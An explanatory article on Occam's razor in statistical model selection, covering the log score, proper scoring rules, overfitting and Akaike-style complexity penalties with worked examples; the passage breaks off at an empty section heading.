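# Occam's razor in predictive model selection: complexity penalties and the log score

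## Scoring a model by its predictions

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, a simpler theory is preferable to a more complicated one. It is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century philosopher who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity", though the modern principle has only a loose connection with him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*. Aristotle had already held that nature does nothing in vain, medieval writers took up the idea, and Isaac Newton later included a ban on superfluous causes among the rules of reasoning in his *Principia*. Statistics uses a narrower definition, in which a simple theory is one with few adjustable parameters, the numbers in a formula that an analyst sets by looking at data.

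### Three claims under one name

A person who prefers the simpler theory may hold any of three beliefs. The strongest is that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 that simpler equations should have higher probabilities before any data arrive, and the philosopher Richard Swinburne has defended the belief as a basic principle of reason. Another is that simpler theories predict better. A simple formula will often come closer to the next measurement than a complicated one fitted to the same data. The weakest is that simpler theories are easier to use. The philosopher Elliott Sober observes in *Ockham's Razor*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that people find simple theories beautiful and easy to understand, but that this does not show why simplicity should bear on truth.

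A false theory can predict better than a true one. Suppose that some quantity rises with temperature along a very slightly bent curve, and that a scientist has ten noisy readings. A straight line is the wrong shape, but a scientist who allows for a bend has to estimate its size from those ten readings. The noise may throw the estimate off so far that the straight line predicts the eleventh reading better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Malcolm Forster thinks scientists care mostly about predictive accuracy, and less about the probability that a hypothesis is exactly right.

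Analysts can test the claim that simpler models predict better by comparing forecasts with outcomes, and it does not hold everywhere. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, point to protein folding and climate forecasting as fields where extremely complex models have brought progress. For court decisions on reoffending, they find little evidence that complex models beat simple ones. The statistical methods in the following sections are meant to help an analyst judge, from the data in hand, whether added complexity will improve prediction. Philosophers dispute what the success of these methods implies about truth. McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, for example, finds strong scientific support for parsimony only where data are noisy.

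### Models, parameters and likelihood

Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, illustrates the statistical problem with a sealed pot on a stove. A thermometer and a pressure gauge yield pairs of readings as the pot heats up, and the task is to say how pressure depends on temperature in general. Two candidate answers are the straight line and the parabola, with x for temperature and y for pressure:

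LIN: y = a + bx

PAR: y = a + bx + cx²

The letters a, b and c are the parameters. Real readings scatter around any smooth curve, so statisticians also describe the scatter, usually with a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on the curve. Its standard deviation is either known or one more parameter to estimate. In this field a *model* is the whole family of curves with their scatter, such as all straight lines with normal scatter. Estimating the parameters leaves a single predictive distribution, called the *fitted model*. A fitted line might predict that the pressure at 80°C will be 122 kilopascals, with a standard deviation of 2.

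Each member of the family assigns a probability to the readings already taken. That probability, viewed as a function of the parameters, is the *likelihood*. The most common way to estimate the parameters is maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the likelihood largest. With normal scatter of a fixed size, these values also minimise the sum of squared distances between the curve and the readings, so maximum likelihood and least squares pick the same curve.

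LIN is *nested* in PAR, because every straight line is a parabola with c equal to zero. The best-fitting parabola can therefore never have a lower likelihood than the best-fitting line. An analyst who keeps adding parameters until there is one for every data point (a saturated model) will fit the noise too, an error called overfitting.

Sober points out that LIN makes more assumptions than PAR, because it is PAR plus the assumption that c is zero. This conflicts with the common description of a simple theory as one that makes few assumptions. Karl Popper used the same nesting against Jeffreys, arguing that any straight line is also a parabola with c at zero, so the true law cannot be more likely to belong to LIN than to PAR. One reply is to restrict PAR to curves whose c differs from zero. The claim about prediction doesn't need this restriction, because the fitted line and the fitted parabola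 are different curves except by coincidence, and either may predict better.

### The log score

Comparing forecasts requires a rule that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Most work on model selection uses the *log score*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome.

Suppose two forecasters announce a chance of rain every morning. Ruth always says 70% and Tom always says 95%. Each day's score is the natural log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. On a wet day Ruth scores log 0.70, or −0.36, and Tom scores log 0.95, or −0.05. On a dry day Ruth scores log 0.30, or −1.20, and Tom scores log 0.05, or −3.00. Over ten days, seven of them wet, Ruth's total is −6.11 and Tom's is −9.35, so Ruth wins by 3.24. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the weather that occurred was about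 25 times (e^3.24) as probable under Ruth's forecasts as under Tom's.

For a continuous quantity such as pressure, the probability density at the outcome replaces the probability. If the fitted line above predicts 122 kilopascals with a standard deviation of 2, and the gauge then reads 125, the density there is 0.065 and the log score is −2.74. Densities depend on the unit of measurement and can exceed one, so a log score can be positive, and its absolute size means little. Switching from kilopascals to pascals lowers every model's score by log 1000, about 6.9, for each reading, but doesn't change the differences between models.

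The log score has two properties that together single it out. One is that it is *proper*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, who trace the log score back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, call a rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by quoting the distribution they really believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Suppose Ruth believes in her 70% but considers announcing some other figure q. Her expected score is

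0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)

and its slope is zero where 0.7/q equals 0.3/(1 − q), which happens only at q = 0.7. Honesty earns her −0.61 a day on average, and copying Tom would earn her −0.93.

Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. If the score were the probability given to the outcome, without the logarithm, Ruth would expect 0.58 from announcing 70% and 0.70 from announcing that rain is certain, so she would do best to exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery show the same failure for continuous forecasts. When the outcome follows a standard normal distribution and the score is the raw density, a forecaster who reports that distribution scores 0.28 on average, while one who puts all the probability in a narrow band around the centre can score nearly 0.40.

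Many other scoring rules are also proper. The best known is the Brier score, proposed by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, which uses squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome. The log score differs from these rules in its *locality*, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the event that happened. Suppose a day may turn out rainy, snowy or dry. One forecaster gives these outcomes 50%, 40% and 10%, another gives them 50%, 25% and 25%, and it rains. Their log scores are identical, since both gave rain 50%. Their Brier scores are −0.42 and −0.375 (higher is better), so the second forecaster scores better only because of how the remaining 50% was divided between the two outcomes that did not happen.

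The uniqueness result goes back to Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979). *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2011) gives the exact form. If more than two outcomes are possible, a rule that depends only on the outcome and the probability given to it is proper only when it equals a positive multiple of the log probability, plus a term that depends on the outcome alone. The extra term is the same for everyone who forecast that day, so it does not affect their ranking. With only two outcomes, requiring the rule to depend only on the outcome and its probability excludes nothing, because the chance of rain already fixes the chance of a dry day, so the example included snow as a third outcome.

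Whether locality is desirable is debatable. If the temperature turns out to be 21 degrees, two forecasters who each gave 21 a probability of 10% get the same score, even if one put the remaining 90% on nearby temperatures and the other put it around 35. Atmospheric scientists have often wanted to give credit for near misses and have proposed scoring rules that do so. The log score can also be exploited when forecasts are densities. Gneiting and Raftery recount that in a 2005 forecasting competition, the data took only certain discrete values, so entrants could gain by placing artificially high density on exactly those values. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, 2013) recommends that analysts who know how much different errors matter in a given application score forecasts accordingly. Often nobody knows this, and then the log score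 is the usual default. It also fits the rest of the theory, since a curve's total log score on independent readings is the logarithm of its likelihood.

### Expected log score and distance from the truth

Scores on ten particular days depend partly on luck. A steadier measure is the *expected log score*, the average a fitted model would earn on new data from the same source. Write f for the true distribution of new data and q for the fitted model's distribution. Then

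expected log score = ∫ f(y) log q(y) dy

with a sum in place of the integral when the outcomes are discrete. Gelman and colleagues abbreviate this as elpd, for expected log predictive density, and write elppd for the total over a new dataset of the same size as the old one, scored point by point.

Ranking models this way is the same as ranking them by how far they are from the truth, on one particular definition of "far". The Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from f is the average, under f, of log(f/q), and it splits into two parts:

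KL(f, q) = ∫ f(y) log f(y) dy − ∫ f(y) log q(y) dy

The second integral is the expected log score. The first does not involve q, so it is the same for every candidate. A model with a higher expected log score therefore has a lower divergence.

If the true chance of rain is 70%, Ruth's divergence is zero and Tom's is 0.32, the gap between their average scores of −0.61 and −0.93. Ruth's average score is still below zero because the weather is partly a matter of chance, and even a perfect forecaster cannot average better than −0.61. The divergence is never negative because the log score is proper, meaning that no forecast beats the true distribution on average. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the true distribution and the forecast can change its value. If the true chance were 95% and the forecast 70%, the divergence would be 0.20 instead of 0.32.

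The first integral depends on the unknown f, so the scores cannot show how close a model is to the truth. The integral cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's, so the scores can still show which of two models is closer. If all the candidates are bad, the best of them may be far from the truth. The expected log score also depends on f, so analysts have to estimate it. The obvious estimate, the model's score on the data used to fit it, is too high on average because the parameters have already adapted to those data.

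### The deviance scale

Statistical software and published tables often report the *deviance*, which is the log score multiplied by minus two. Ruth's −6.11 becomes 12.22 and Tom's −9.35 becomes 18.69, and a lower deviance is better. The factor is convenient for normal distributions because the log of a normal density contains minus one half of the squared error, measured in standard deviations, so multiplying by minus two leaves a sum of squares plus a constant.

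Even without the factor of two, authors use different signs for the score. Gneiting and Raftery treat it as a reward, so higher is better, but most of the more recent literature treats it as a loss, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). From here on, scores are in natural-log units and higher is better, unless the word deviance appears.

### One best value or a spread of values

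Statisticians fit models in two ways. A classical fit uses one value for each parameter, usually the maximum-likelihood value, and predicts as though that value were exactly right. A Bayesian fit starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible parameter values. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the *posterior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each value is given the data. To predict, the analyst averages the forecasts of all the parameter values, weighting each by its posterior probability. Software does this by drawing many values from the posterior. For each data point, it averages the probabilities that the draws assign, then takes the logarithm of that average.

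Maximum-likelihood and Bayesian forecasts can differ sharply when data are scarce. Suppose a model has one parameter, a constant daily chance of rain, and the first three days are wet. The maximum-likelihood estimate is 100%, so the first dry day gives a log score of minus infinity. A Bayesian who began by treating every chance from 0 to 100% as equally plausible would forecast rain at 80%, and a dry day would give a score of −1.61. After 700 wet days in 1,000, the two forecasts are 70% and 69.96%.

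They converge because the posterior contains only one factor from the prior but one from each data point. Gelman and colleagues add that the prior matters in estimating the parameters but should not be part of the score, which measures how well the forecasts match the data. Convergence fails for some models, including mixtures of several distributions and heavily overparameterised models, in which many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. A single best value represents the posterior badly for these models.

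## Why the largest model always fits the data in hand best

When one model contains another, the larger model's best fit to the data is at least as good as the smaller model's. For example, the best-fitting parabola never fits worse than the best-fitting line. To see why, let S be the set of parameter values in the smaller model and L the set in the larger one. L includes all of S, and the two models give the data the same probability at every shared value. The value in S with the highest likelihood is also in L, so the highest likelihood in L is at least as high.

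The two likelihoods are equal only if the larger model's best value lies in S. For the line and the parabola, the best-fitting bend would have to be exactly zero, which noise makes almost impossible. Adding a column of random digits to a regression on past weather would therefore almost certainly improve the fit.

The proof requires the larger model to contain the smaller one, not just to have more parameters. The family y = ax² + bx³ + cx⁴ has more parameters than a straight line, but all its curves pass through the origin, so a line may fit better. The proof also applies only to maximum likelihood fits. A Bayesian forecast that averages over a larger model's parameters can score worse than a smaller model's, even on the data used to fit it.

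### The saturated model

A chain of ever larger models ends with the saturated model, whose parameters fit each data point separately. *Deviance*, a chapter of lecture notes from Durham University, describes this as "joining the dots" and compares a chain of models on 168 monthly counts of polio cases in the United States. A model with one constant rate has a log score 171.5 units worse than the saturated model's. Adding five parameters for a time trend and seasonal cycles reduces the difference to 144.4, and adding one for temperature reduces it to 138.4. Eliminating the remaining difference takes another 161 parameters, which brings the total to one per month.

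The saturated model is rarely of scientific interest in itself, according to *Comparing generalised linear models*, APTS's training notes for doctoral students in statistics. Statisticians mostly use it as a benchmark for the fit of smaller models. It usually predicts badly, but some very large models fit their data perfectly and still predict well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) examines this puzzle.

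### Ten tosses of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. In the smallest model, the coin is fair and there are no parameters to fit, so the log score is 10 log 0.5, or −6.93. A larger model allows any constant chance of heads. The maximum-likelihood estimate is 0.7, which raises the score to 7 log 0.7 + 3 log 0.3, or −6.11. The saturated model gives each toss its own chance of heads, and the best fit sets it to 1 for tosses that came up heads and 0 for tosses that came up tails. Every observed outcome then has probability 1, so the score is 0, the highest possible.

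Suppose we toss the coin ten more times and apply the saturated model's forecast for each original toss to the new toss in the same position. The first time a forecast is wrong, the model's total log score falls to minus infinity, because it gave the actual outcome a probability of zero, and later correct forecasts can't raise it. If the coin is fair, the chance that all ten new tosses match the forecasts is 1 in 1,024.

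The fitted chance of 0.7 fails less badly. If the coin is fair, this model's expected total score on ten new tosses is 5 log 0.7 + 5 log 0.3, or −7.80, compared with −6.93 for the fair-coin model. Estimating the bias gained 0.82 on the old tosses and loses 0.87 on the new ones. The model overfitted by adjusting its parameter to two extra heads that came up by chance.

### Eight schools

The second example comes from a study for the Educational Testing Service of coaching for the SAT-V, the verbal part of an American college admissions test. Scores run from 200 to 800 with a standard deviation of about 100. Eight high schools each ran a separate randomised experiment. According to R Documentation's *8-schools example data*, each school considered its own programme very successful, and there was no prior reason to think any one programme better than another. Gelman and colleagues give the estimated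 gains in points, with their standard errors, which measure how far chance alone would typically move each estimate.

| School | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 |
| G | 18 | 10 |
| H | 12 | 18 |
| B | 8 | 10 |
| D | 7 | 11 |
| F | 1 | 11 |
| E | −1 | 9 |
| C | −3 | 16 |

The analysis treats each estimate as one data point, normally distributed around the school's true effect with a known standard deviation. One model, *complete pooling*, assumes that coaching has the same effect at every school. Its best estimate of that effect is about 7.7 points, an average that gives more weight to the more precise experiments. The other model, *no pooling*, gives each school its own effect. It has eight parameters for eight data points, so it is saturated and its estimates are the numbers in the table.

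The no-pooling model must fit better, because complete pooling is its special case in which all eight effects are equal. Gelman and colleagues report deviances, where lower is better, of 54.6 for no pooling and 59.4 for complete pooling, which correspond to log scores of −27.3 and −29.7. The saturated model's log score does not reach zero here, because its forecasts include the known scatter and so spread their probability over a range of results.

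The gap of nearly five is smaller than chance alone would produce on average. If the true effect were the same in every school, eight separate estimates would still lower the deviance by an average of seven, because they would follow the chance scatter around the common value. Suppose that effect were 7.7 points, and each school repeated its experiment. On the new results, complete pooling would have an average deviance of 62.6 and no pooling 67.3, a difference as large as no pooling's advantage on the original data. No pooling would do worse because its forecast for each school would repeat the chance error in that school's first result. School A's forecast of 28 points, for example, would be about 20 too high.

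### A curve through every point

In both examples the saturated model's score has a ceiling. Probabilities cannot exceed one, and the schools' standard errors are fixed in advance. If an analyst fits a curve to measurements and also estimates the size of the noise, the ceiling can disappear. For n readings with normal noise of standard deviation σ, let R be the sum of squared distances between the readings and the curve. Then

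log-likelihood = −n log σ − R/(2σ²) − (n/2) log 2π

When the curve misses some of the readings, R is positive. Shrinking σ then raises the first term but eventually lowers the second term faster, so the likelihood is highest at σ² = R/n. When the curve passes through every reading, R is zero and the second term vanishes. The likelihood then grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so no maximum-likelihood estimate exists.

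A polynomial of degree six has seven coefficients, so it can pass through any seven points with different x-values. *Statistical Rethinking Chapter 7*, a set of notes on Richard McElreath's textbook, fits one to seven readings of brain volume and body mass. Because the curve passes through every reading, each tenfold cut in the noise standard deviation σ adds 16.1 to the log score, and an estimated σ would shrink to zero. The notes therefore fix σ at 0.001. At that value, a new reading 0.01 away from the curve scores about −44.

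The problem can arise with much less data. *Spread Divergence* (2018) gives the smallest case, fitting a normal distribution with free mean and variance to a single reading. Setting the mean equal to the reading and shrinking the variance towards zero increases the likelihood without limit. Larger datasets are also at risk if the noise can vary from point to point, because the curve then needs to hit only one reading, where the noise can shrink independently of the noise elsewhere. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) explains this for neural networks that predict both an average and a noise level, and proves that penalising wiggliness in only one of the two is not enough.

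### Two sources of a better fit

A larger model does not always overfit. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober attribute any gain in fit over a smaller model to two sources: the larger model may contain a distribution closer to the truth than any in the smaller one, and its extra parameters adapt to the noise in the sample.

Estimating the coin's bias raised the score from −6.931 to −6.109, a gain of 0.823. Suppose the true chance of heads is 60%. A forecast of 60% would have scored −6.325 on the ten tosses, so 0.607 of the gain comes from moving the forecast from 50% to the true chance. The other 0.216 comes from moving it past the true chance to 70%, the share of heads in this sample. The table divides the gain in the same way for three possible true chances and also gives each fitted model's average score on ten new tosses.

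| True chance of heads | Gain from getting closer to the truth | Gain from fitting noise | New tosses, forecast of 0.7 | New tosses, fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.823 | −7.80 | −6.93 |
| 60% | 0.607 | 0.216 | −6.96 | −6.93 |
| 70% | 0.823 | 0 | −6.11 | −6.93 |

The total gain is the same in every row because it depends only on the ten tosses in hand. How it divides depends on the true chance of heads, which the analyst does not know. In the middle row the coin is biased, so the fair-coin model is false and the larger model contains the truth, but the fair-coin forecast is slightly better than the fitted one. The fitted forecast of 0.7 is better only if the true chance of heads is above about 60.3%.

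### Optimism

To compare models fairly, an analyst needs to know how much a model's score on its own data overstates its score on new data. The average size of this overstatement, over all the datasets that the same source might have produced, is the model's *optimism*. For maximum-likelihood fits it is never negative, and the proof combines two facts already established. Let the *best member* of a model be the parameter value with the highest expected log score, which is the value closest to the truth. Nobody knows which value this is, but it does not depend on the sample. Then, averaging over possible datasets:

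1. On the data in hand, the fitted value scores at least as high as the best member, because maximum likelihood picks the value with the highest score on those data.
2. The best member scores the same on old data as on new data, because nobody used the old data to choose it.
3. On new data, the best member scores at least as high as the fitted value, by definition.

So the fitted value's average score on the data used to fit it is at least as high as its average score on new data. This holds even when the model contains the true distribution, because its parameters still have to be estimated from a finite sample.

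The term comes from work on prediction errors. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, traced the bias to using the same data to fit the model and to check it. In one simulation, Efron drew 100 datasets of 20 cases each and fitted a three-parameter rule for sorting cases into two classes. On average, the rules misclassified 25.4% of the cases they were fitted to and would have misclassified 34.2% of new ones. The error rate on the fitted cases was lower than the rate on new cases in 80% of the datasets but not in the rest, so a correction that is right on average can still make the estimate worse for a particular dataset. Efron would have preferred to estimate the gap for the dataset in hand but settled for its average, and the criteria in the following sections mostly estimate the average too.

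If every model had the same optimism, it would cancel when two models' scores are compared, and the fit alone would rank the models correctly. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015), in *Modeling Basics*, warn that this almost never happens in practice. As a model becomes more flexible, the curve of its error on old data differs from the curve for new data in shape as well as height. Gelman and colleagues note that comparing raw fits is reasonable when the models have the same number of parameters, estimated in the same way. Otherwise, the analyst has to estimate the optimism of each model, and Hirotugu Akaike found a way to do so from the number of parameters.

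### Why more data help

Suppose a fair coin lands heads 520 times in 1,000 tosses. Like seven heads in ten, this is 1.26 standard deviations above the average. The fitted chance of heads is 0.52. Compared with the fair-coin forecast, its total log score is 0.80 higher on these tosses and, on average, 0.80 lower on 1,000 new ones. These totals are close to the 0.82 and 0.87 from ten tosses, but the loss per toss has fallen from 0.087 to 0.0008.

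The reason is that each data point has less influence on its own prediction. Tibshirani and Wasserman work this out for squared error, where lower is better. Their formula for the average optimism per reading is

(2/n) × the sum, over all n readings, of the covariance between a reading and its fitted value

Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. If the model is a single average, each reading has weight 1/n in its own fitted value, so the covariance between the two is σ²/n. Over all n readings the covariances sum to σ², which makes the optimism 2σ²/n per reading. With ten readings, the average squared error is 0.9σ² on the old data and 1.1σ² on new data. With 1,000 readings, the figures are 0.999σ² and 1.001σ². The saturated model's gap doesn't shrink with more data, because each new reading adds a parameter. Each fitted value is the reading itself, so the error is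 always zero on the old data and 2σ² on new data.

According to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology's course material for *MA8701 Advanced methods in statistical inference and learning*, the same formula holds approximately for the log score on yes-or-no outcomes, but not in general for a count of wrong predictions. Efron derived a separate bias estimate for such counts and tried it on an American football player's field-goal attempts. The two-parameter model predicted success or failure from the length of the kick. When fitted to 100 kicks, it got 31 wrong, and Efron estimated that this error rate was too low by 1.2 percentage points. When fitted to a random 20 of those kicks, it got 8 wrong, and the estimated bias rose to 6.6 points.

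More data also increase the gain from a parameter that captures a real effect. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a forecaster who knows this scores an average of 0.02 higher per toss than the fair-coin forecast. The advantage is 0.2 over ten tosses, which is less than the typical loss from estimating the bias with ten tosses. Over 1,000 tosses the advantage is 20, while the average loss from estimating the bias with 1,000 tosses is still below one.

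## Correcting the fit for the number of parameters: Akaike's criterion

In 1973 the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a way to estimate a model's optimism from the data in hand alone. If an analyst fits a model by maximum likelihood, its optimism is approximately k, the number of parameters the analyst estimated. Subtracting k from the fit gives an estimate of the expected log score on new data:

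estimated expected log score = maximised log-likelihood − k

For linear models with normal noise of known size, the penalty is exactly k, and a few lines of algebra show why.

### Normal data with known noise

Suppose n readings scatter around one true value μ, with a normal distribution whose standard deviation σ is known. The maximum-likelihood estimate of μ is the average of the readings, ȳ. An identity links the readings' distances from the two values:

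Σ(yᵢ − μ)² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² + n(ȳ − μ)²

The log score here is a constant minus the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ². On the readings used to compute it, ȳ therefore scores higher than the true value μ by n(ȳ − μ)²/(2σ²). The variance of ȳ, an average of n readings, is σ²/n, so the average value of (ȳ − μ)² is σ²/n and the average gain is ½.

Each of n new readings differs from ȳ by its own noise plus the error in ȳ. The noise and the error are independent, so the expected sum of squares about ȳ is nσ² + n(ȳ − μ)², compared with nσ² about the true value μ. The expected loss in log score from using ȳ is therefore n(ȳ − μ)²/2σ², which is again ½ on average. The optimism is the gain plus the loss, or 1, which equals the model's number of parameters.

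The n readings are the coordinates of a point in n dimensions. Noise moves this point away from the true values, and the squared movement averages σ² in each of n perpendicular directions. A linear model with k parameters, such as a straight line (k = 2), can follow any movement in k of these directions and none in the others, so least squares absorbs the noise in k directions and leaves it in the other n − k. If the model has the wrong shape, it also misses part of the true curve. Let λ be the squared size of the missed part, divided by σ².

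| Forecast | Average sum of squared errors, in units of σ² |
|---|---|
| Best member of the model, old or new data | n + λ |
| Fitted model, data in hand | n − k + λ |
| Fitted model, new data | n + k + λ |

Halving these figures converts them to log scores. Fitting raises the score on the old data by k/2 and lowers the score on new data by k/2, so the optimism is k. The term λ appears in every row and cancels. The penalty is therefore exact at any sample size, even for a model of the wrong shape, as Maier (2013) proves in *Information criteria for deciding between normal regression models*. The proof requires the right value of σ and assumes new readings at the same x-values as the old ones.

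### The general argument

Most models are nonlinear, and the size of the noise is usually unknown. Akaike's argument covers these cases because, with enough data, a log-likelihood is close to a parabola near its peak. Cavanaugh and Neath (2019) give a modern version in *The Akaike information criterion*. For a model with one parameter, let θ̂ be the fitted value and θ₀ the value for the model's best member.

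1. Expand the log-likelihood of the data in hand around θ̂. The slope at a peak is zero, so the first term that matters is the squared one, and θ̂ scores higher than θ₀ by about ½c(θ̂ − θ₀)², where c is the curvature at the peak. This step assumes that the peak lies inside the range of allowed values, and that the sample is large enough for a parabola to fit well between θ̂ and θ₀.
2. Expand the expected score on new data around its own peak, θ₀. On new data θ̂ scores lower than θ₀ by about the same ½c(θ̂ − θ₀)². This step assumes that the curvature in the sample is close to the average curvature.
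3. At θ₀ itself, as in the earlier proof, the average score is the same on old and new data.
4. Average (θ̂ − θ₀)² over possible datasets. In large samples this average is 1/c, so the gain and the loss are each ½. This step assumes that the model contains the true distribution.

With k parameters, the gain and the loss are each k/2, provided the log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction. If changing some parameter did not affect the predictions, the data could not determine its value and step 4 would fail.

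The assumption in step 4 is awkward because an analyst usually compares several models, most of which must be false. Cavanaugh and Neath call it strong. Akaike's 1973 paper, *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, studied models that are "not too false", according to the commentary de Leeuw (2011) published under the same title. This means that their distance from the truth is comparable to the error in estimating the parameters. De Leeuw describes the original as an ideas paper that gives its expansions without precise conditions, and says that Akaike and his students later published a rigorous version. Scientists often check the assumption informally. *A regularization-independent Information Criterion for correlated data* (2026), for example, treats a model as correctly specified in practice if its fit passes a quality test.

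### AIC on two scales

Akaike put the estimate on the deviance scale, where lower is better:

AIC = −2 × maximised log-likelihood + 2k

AIC stands for Akaike information criterion. The table gives the results for the coin and the eight schools.

| Model | k | Fit | Fit minus k | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | −6.93 | −6.93 | 13.9 |
| Coin with one estimated chance of heads | 1 | −6.11 | −7.11 | 14.2 |
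| Coin with a separate chance for each toss | 10 | 0 | −10 | 20 |
| Schools, complete pooling | 1 | −29.7 | −30.7 | 61.4 |
| Schools, no pooling | 8 | −27.3 | −35.3 | 70.6 |

Akaike's criterion favors an extra parameter only if it raises the log score by more than 1. With seven heads in ten tosses, estimating the chance of heads raises the log score by only 0.82, so the fair coin scores better by 0.18. With eight heads the increase would be 1.93, and the estimated chance would score better. For the schools, a single common effect scores clearly better, by 4.6 log-score units or 9.2 on the deviance scale, because seven extra parameters improved the fit by only 2.4.

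Larger models can also score best. For the monthly polio counts, with fit measured relative to the saturated model, the scores after the penalty are −172.5 for one parameter, −150.4 for six, −145.4 for seven and −168 for the saturated model's 168. The seven-parameter model, which includes temperature, has the best score.

De Leeuw recounts a more extreme case from Akaike's paper. The models were autoregressions, which predict the next value of a series from earlier ones. The statistician Peter Whittle had used a sequence of likelihood tests to choose a model with four earlier values for one series, but AIC was lowest with 65. Akaike took this as a dramatic sign that such tests mislead. However, AIC is known to tend to select models that are too large.

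Only differences in AIC are meaningful, and only between models of the same data. The count k includes every estimated quantity, so a straight line with unknown noise has three parameters. Cavanaugh and Neath point out that if one model uses a normal distribution and another a gamma distribution, both log-likelihoods must keep their constant terms. They also warn against comparing a model of a quantity with a model of its logarithm. The two densities are in different units, just as densities per pascal and per kilopascal are, and the analyst must first convert them to the same unit.

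### When no candidate is true

The Japanese statistician Kei Takeuchi removed the assumption in step 4 in 1976. The gain and the loss still depend on the curvature of the log-likelihood and on how much the estimates vary from sample to sample, but when the model is false the curvature no longer determines the variation. Takeuchi's penalty therefore uses two matrices. One, I, holds the average curvature in each direction. The other, J, measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies from one data point to another. The penalty is

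trace(J I⁻¹)

where the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. If the model contains the truth, I and J are equal, their ratio is the identity matrix, and the trace is k.

Takeuchi's penalty can be larger or smaller than k. For a normal distribution with free mean and standard deviation, AIC deducts 2, while Takeuchi's penalty is (κ + 1)/2, where κ is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Normal data have κ = 3, which gives a penalty of 2. Data spread evenly between two limits have κ = 1.8, which gives 1.4. Data from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, have κ = 6, which gives 3.5. Outliers make the estimated standard deviation vary more than the normal model implies, so fitting it adds more optimism.

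The same formula applies when the error bars are the wrong size. Maier's exact result for linear models multiplies the penalty k by the true noise variance divided by the assumed one. If every school's standard error were really 20% larger than stated, the penalty would be 1.44 per parameter instead of 1. The polio models may also understate the variance, because they treat the counts as Poisson, with variance equal to the mean. The seven-parameter model's residual deviance is 276.8, or 1.7 for each of its 161 residual degrees of freedom, compared with about 1 expected for large Poisson counts. Even with a penalty of 1.7 per parameter, temperature would be worth including, because it raised the log score by 6.0.

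In practice the analyst has to estimate I and J from the data, and the estimate can be poor. In the normal example it depends on fourth powers, so a single outlier can dominate it. Cavanaugh and Neath conclude that Takeuchi's criterion may have no visible advantage over AIC. They argue that where AIC's penalty is badly wrong, the model usually fits so badly that the penalty hardly matters. Suppose a straight line misses a bend, the missed part has the same variance as the noise, and the analyst also estimates the noise. Takeuchi's penalty for the line is then 1.75 and AIC's is 3. With 50 readings the right curve fits about 17 units better, so a penalty error of 1.25 is unlikely to change the choice.

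Takeuchi's penalty is also hard to compute for large models. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) applies it to neural networks, where forming and inverting the full matrix is infeasible, so it uses an approximation based on the diagonal entries. *Model Selection Principles in Misspecified Models* (2010) notes that in large samples the criterion is equivalent to leaving out each data point in turn and predicting it from the rest.

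### When data are few

An analyst who also estimates the noise makes a second error. The fitted curve follows some of the noise, so the errors that remain are too small, and the estimated standard deviation is too low on average. The fitted model then forecasts new data with too much confidence. If a linear model contains the truth and the noise is normal, the average optimism has an exact value:

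k × n/(n − k − 1)

where k now includes the noise parameter. Deducting this instead of k gives the corrected criterion, AICc. Cavanaugh and Neath credit the regression formula to Nariaki Sugiura in 1978. Clifford Hurvich and Chih-Ling Tsai extended it in 1989 to nonlinear regression and to autoregressions. The correction needs only n and k, an advantage that *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (2025) stresses.

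Gelman and colleagues use a straight line to predict the incumbent party's vote share in 15 American presidential elections from economic growth. The model has three parameters and a maximised log-likelihood of −40.3, so its AIC is 86.6. The corrected penalty is 3 × 15/11, or 4.09, instead of 3. This lowers the estimated score from −43.3 to −44.4 and gives an AICc of 88.8.

With less data, the correction can be much larger than the original penalty. The table shows the penalties for polynomials fitted to seven readings, as in the brain volume and body mass example, when the analyst also estimates the noise.

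| Polynomial | k | AIC's penalty | AICc's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Parabola | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Cubic | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| Fourth degree | 6 | 6 | infinite |

The last entry is infinite because a curve with five coefficients fits seven readings so closely that the noise estimate is often close to zero, which makes the average score on new data minus infinity. AIC's penalty for this curve would be only 3 more than for the straight line. Cavanaugh and Neath warn that AIC is much too favourable to large models when k is around n/2, and they cite an earlier caution that AIC may keep falling as an analyst adds parameters.

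The AICc correction applies only when the analyst estimates the noise. Maier lists astrophysics papers that used AICc to compare models of the universe's expansion, although the noise was already known from the measurements' error bars. Plain AIC was right for those data, as it is for the eight schools. For the no-pooling model, with eight parameters and eight data points, the AICc formula would give a penalty of −64, which would strongly favor the model instead of penalizing it.

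### Penalties from covariance

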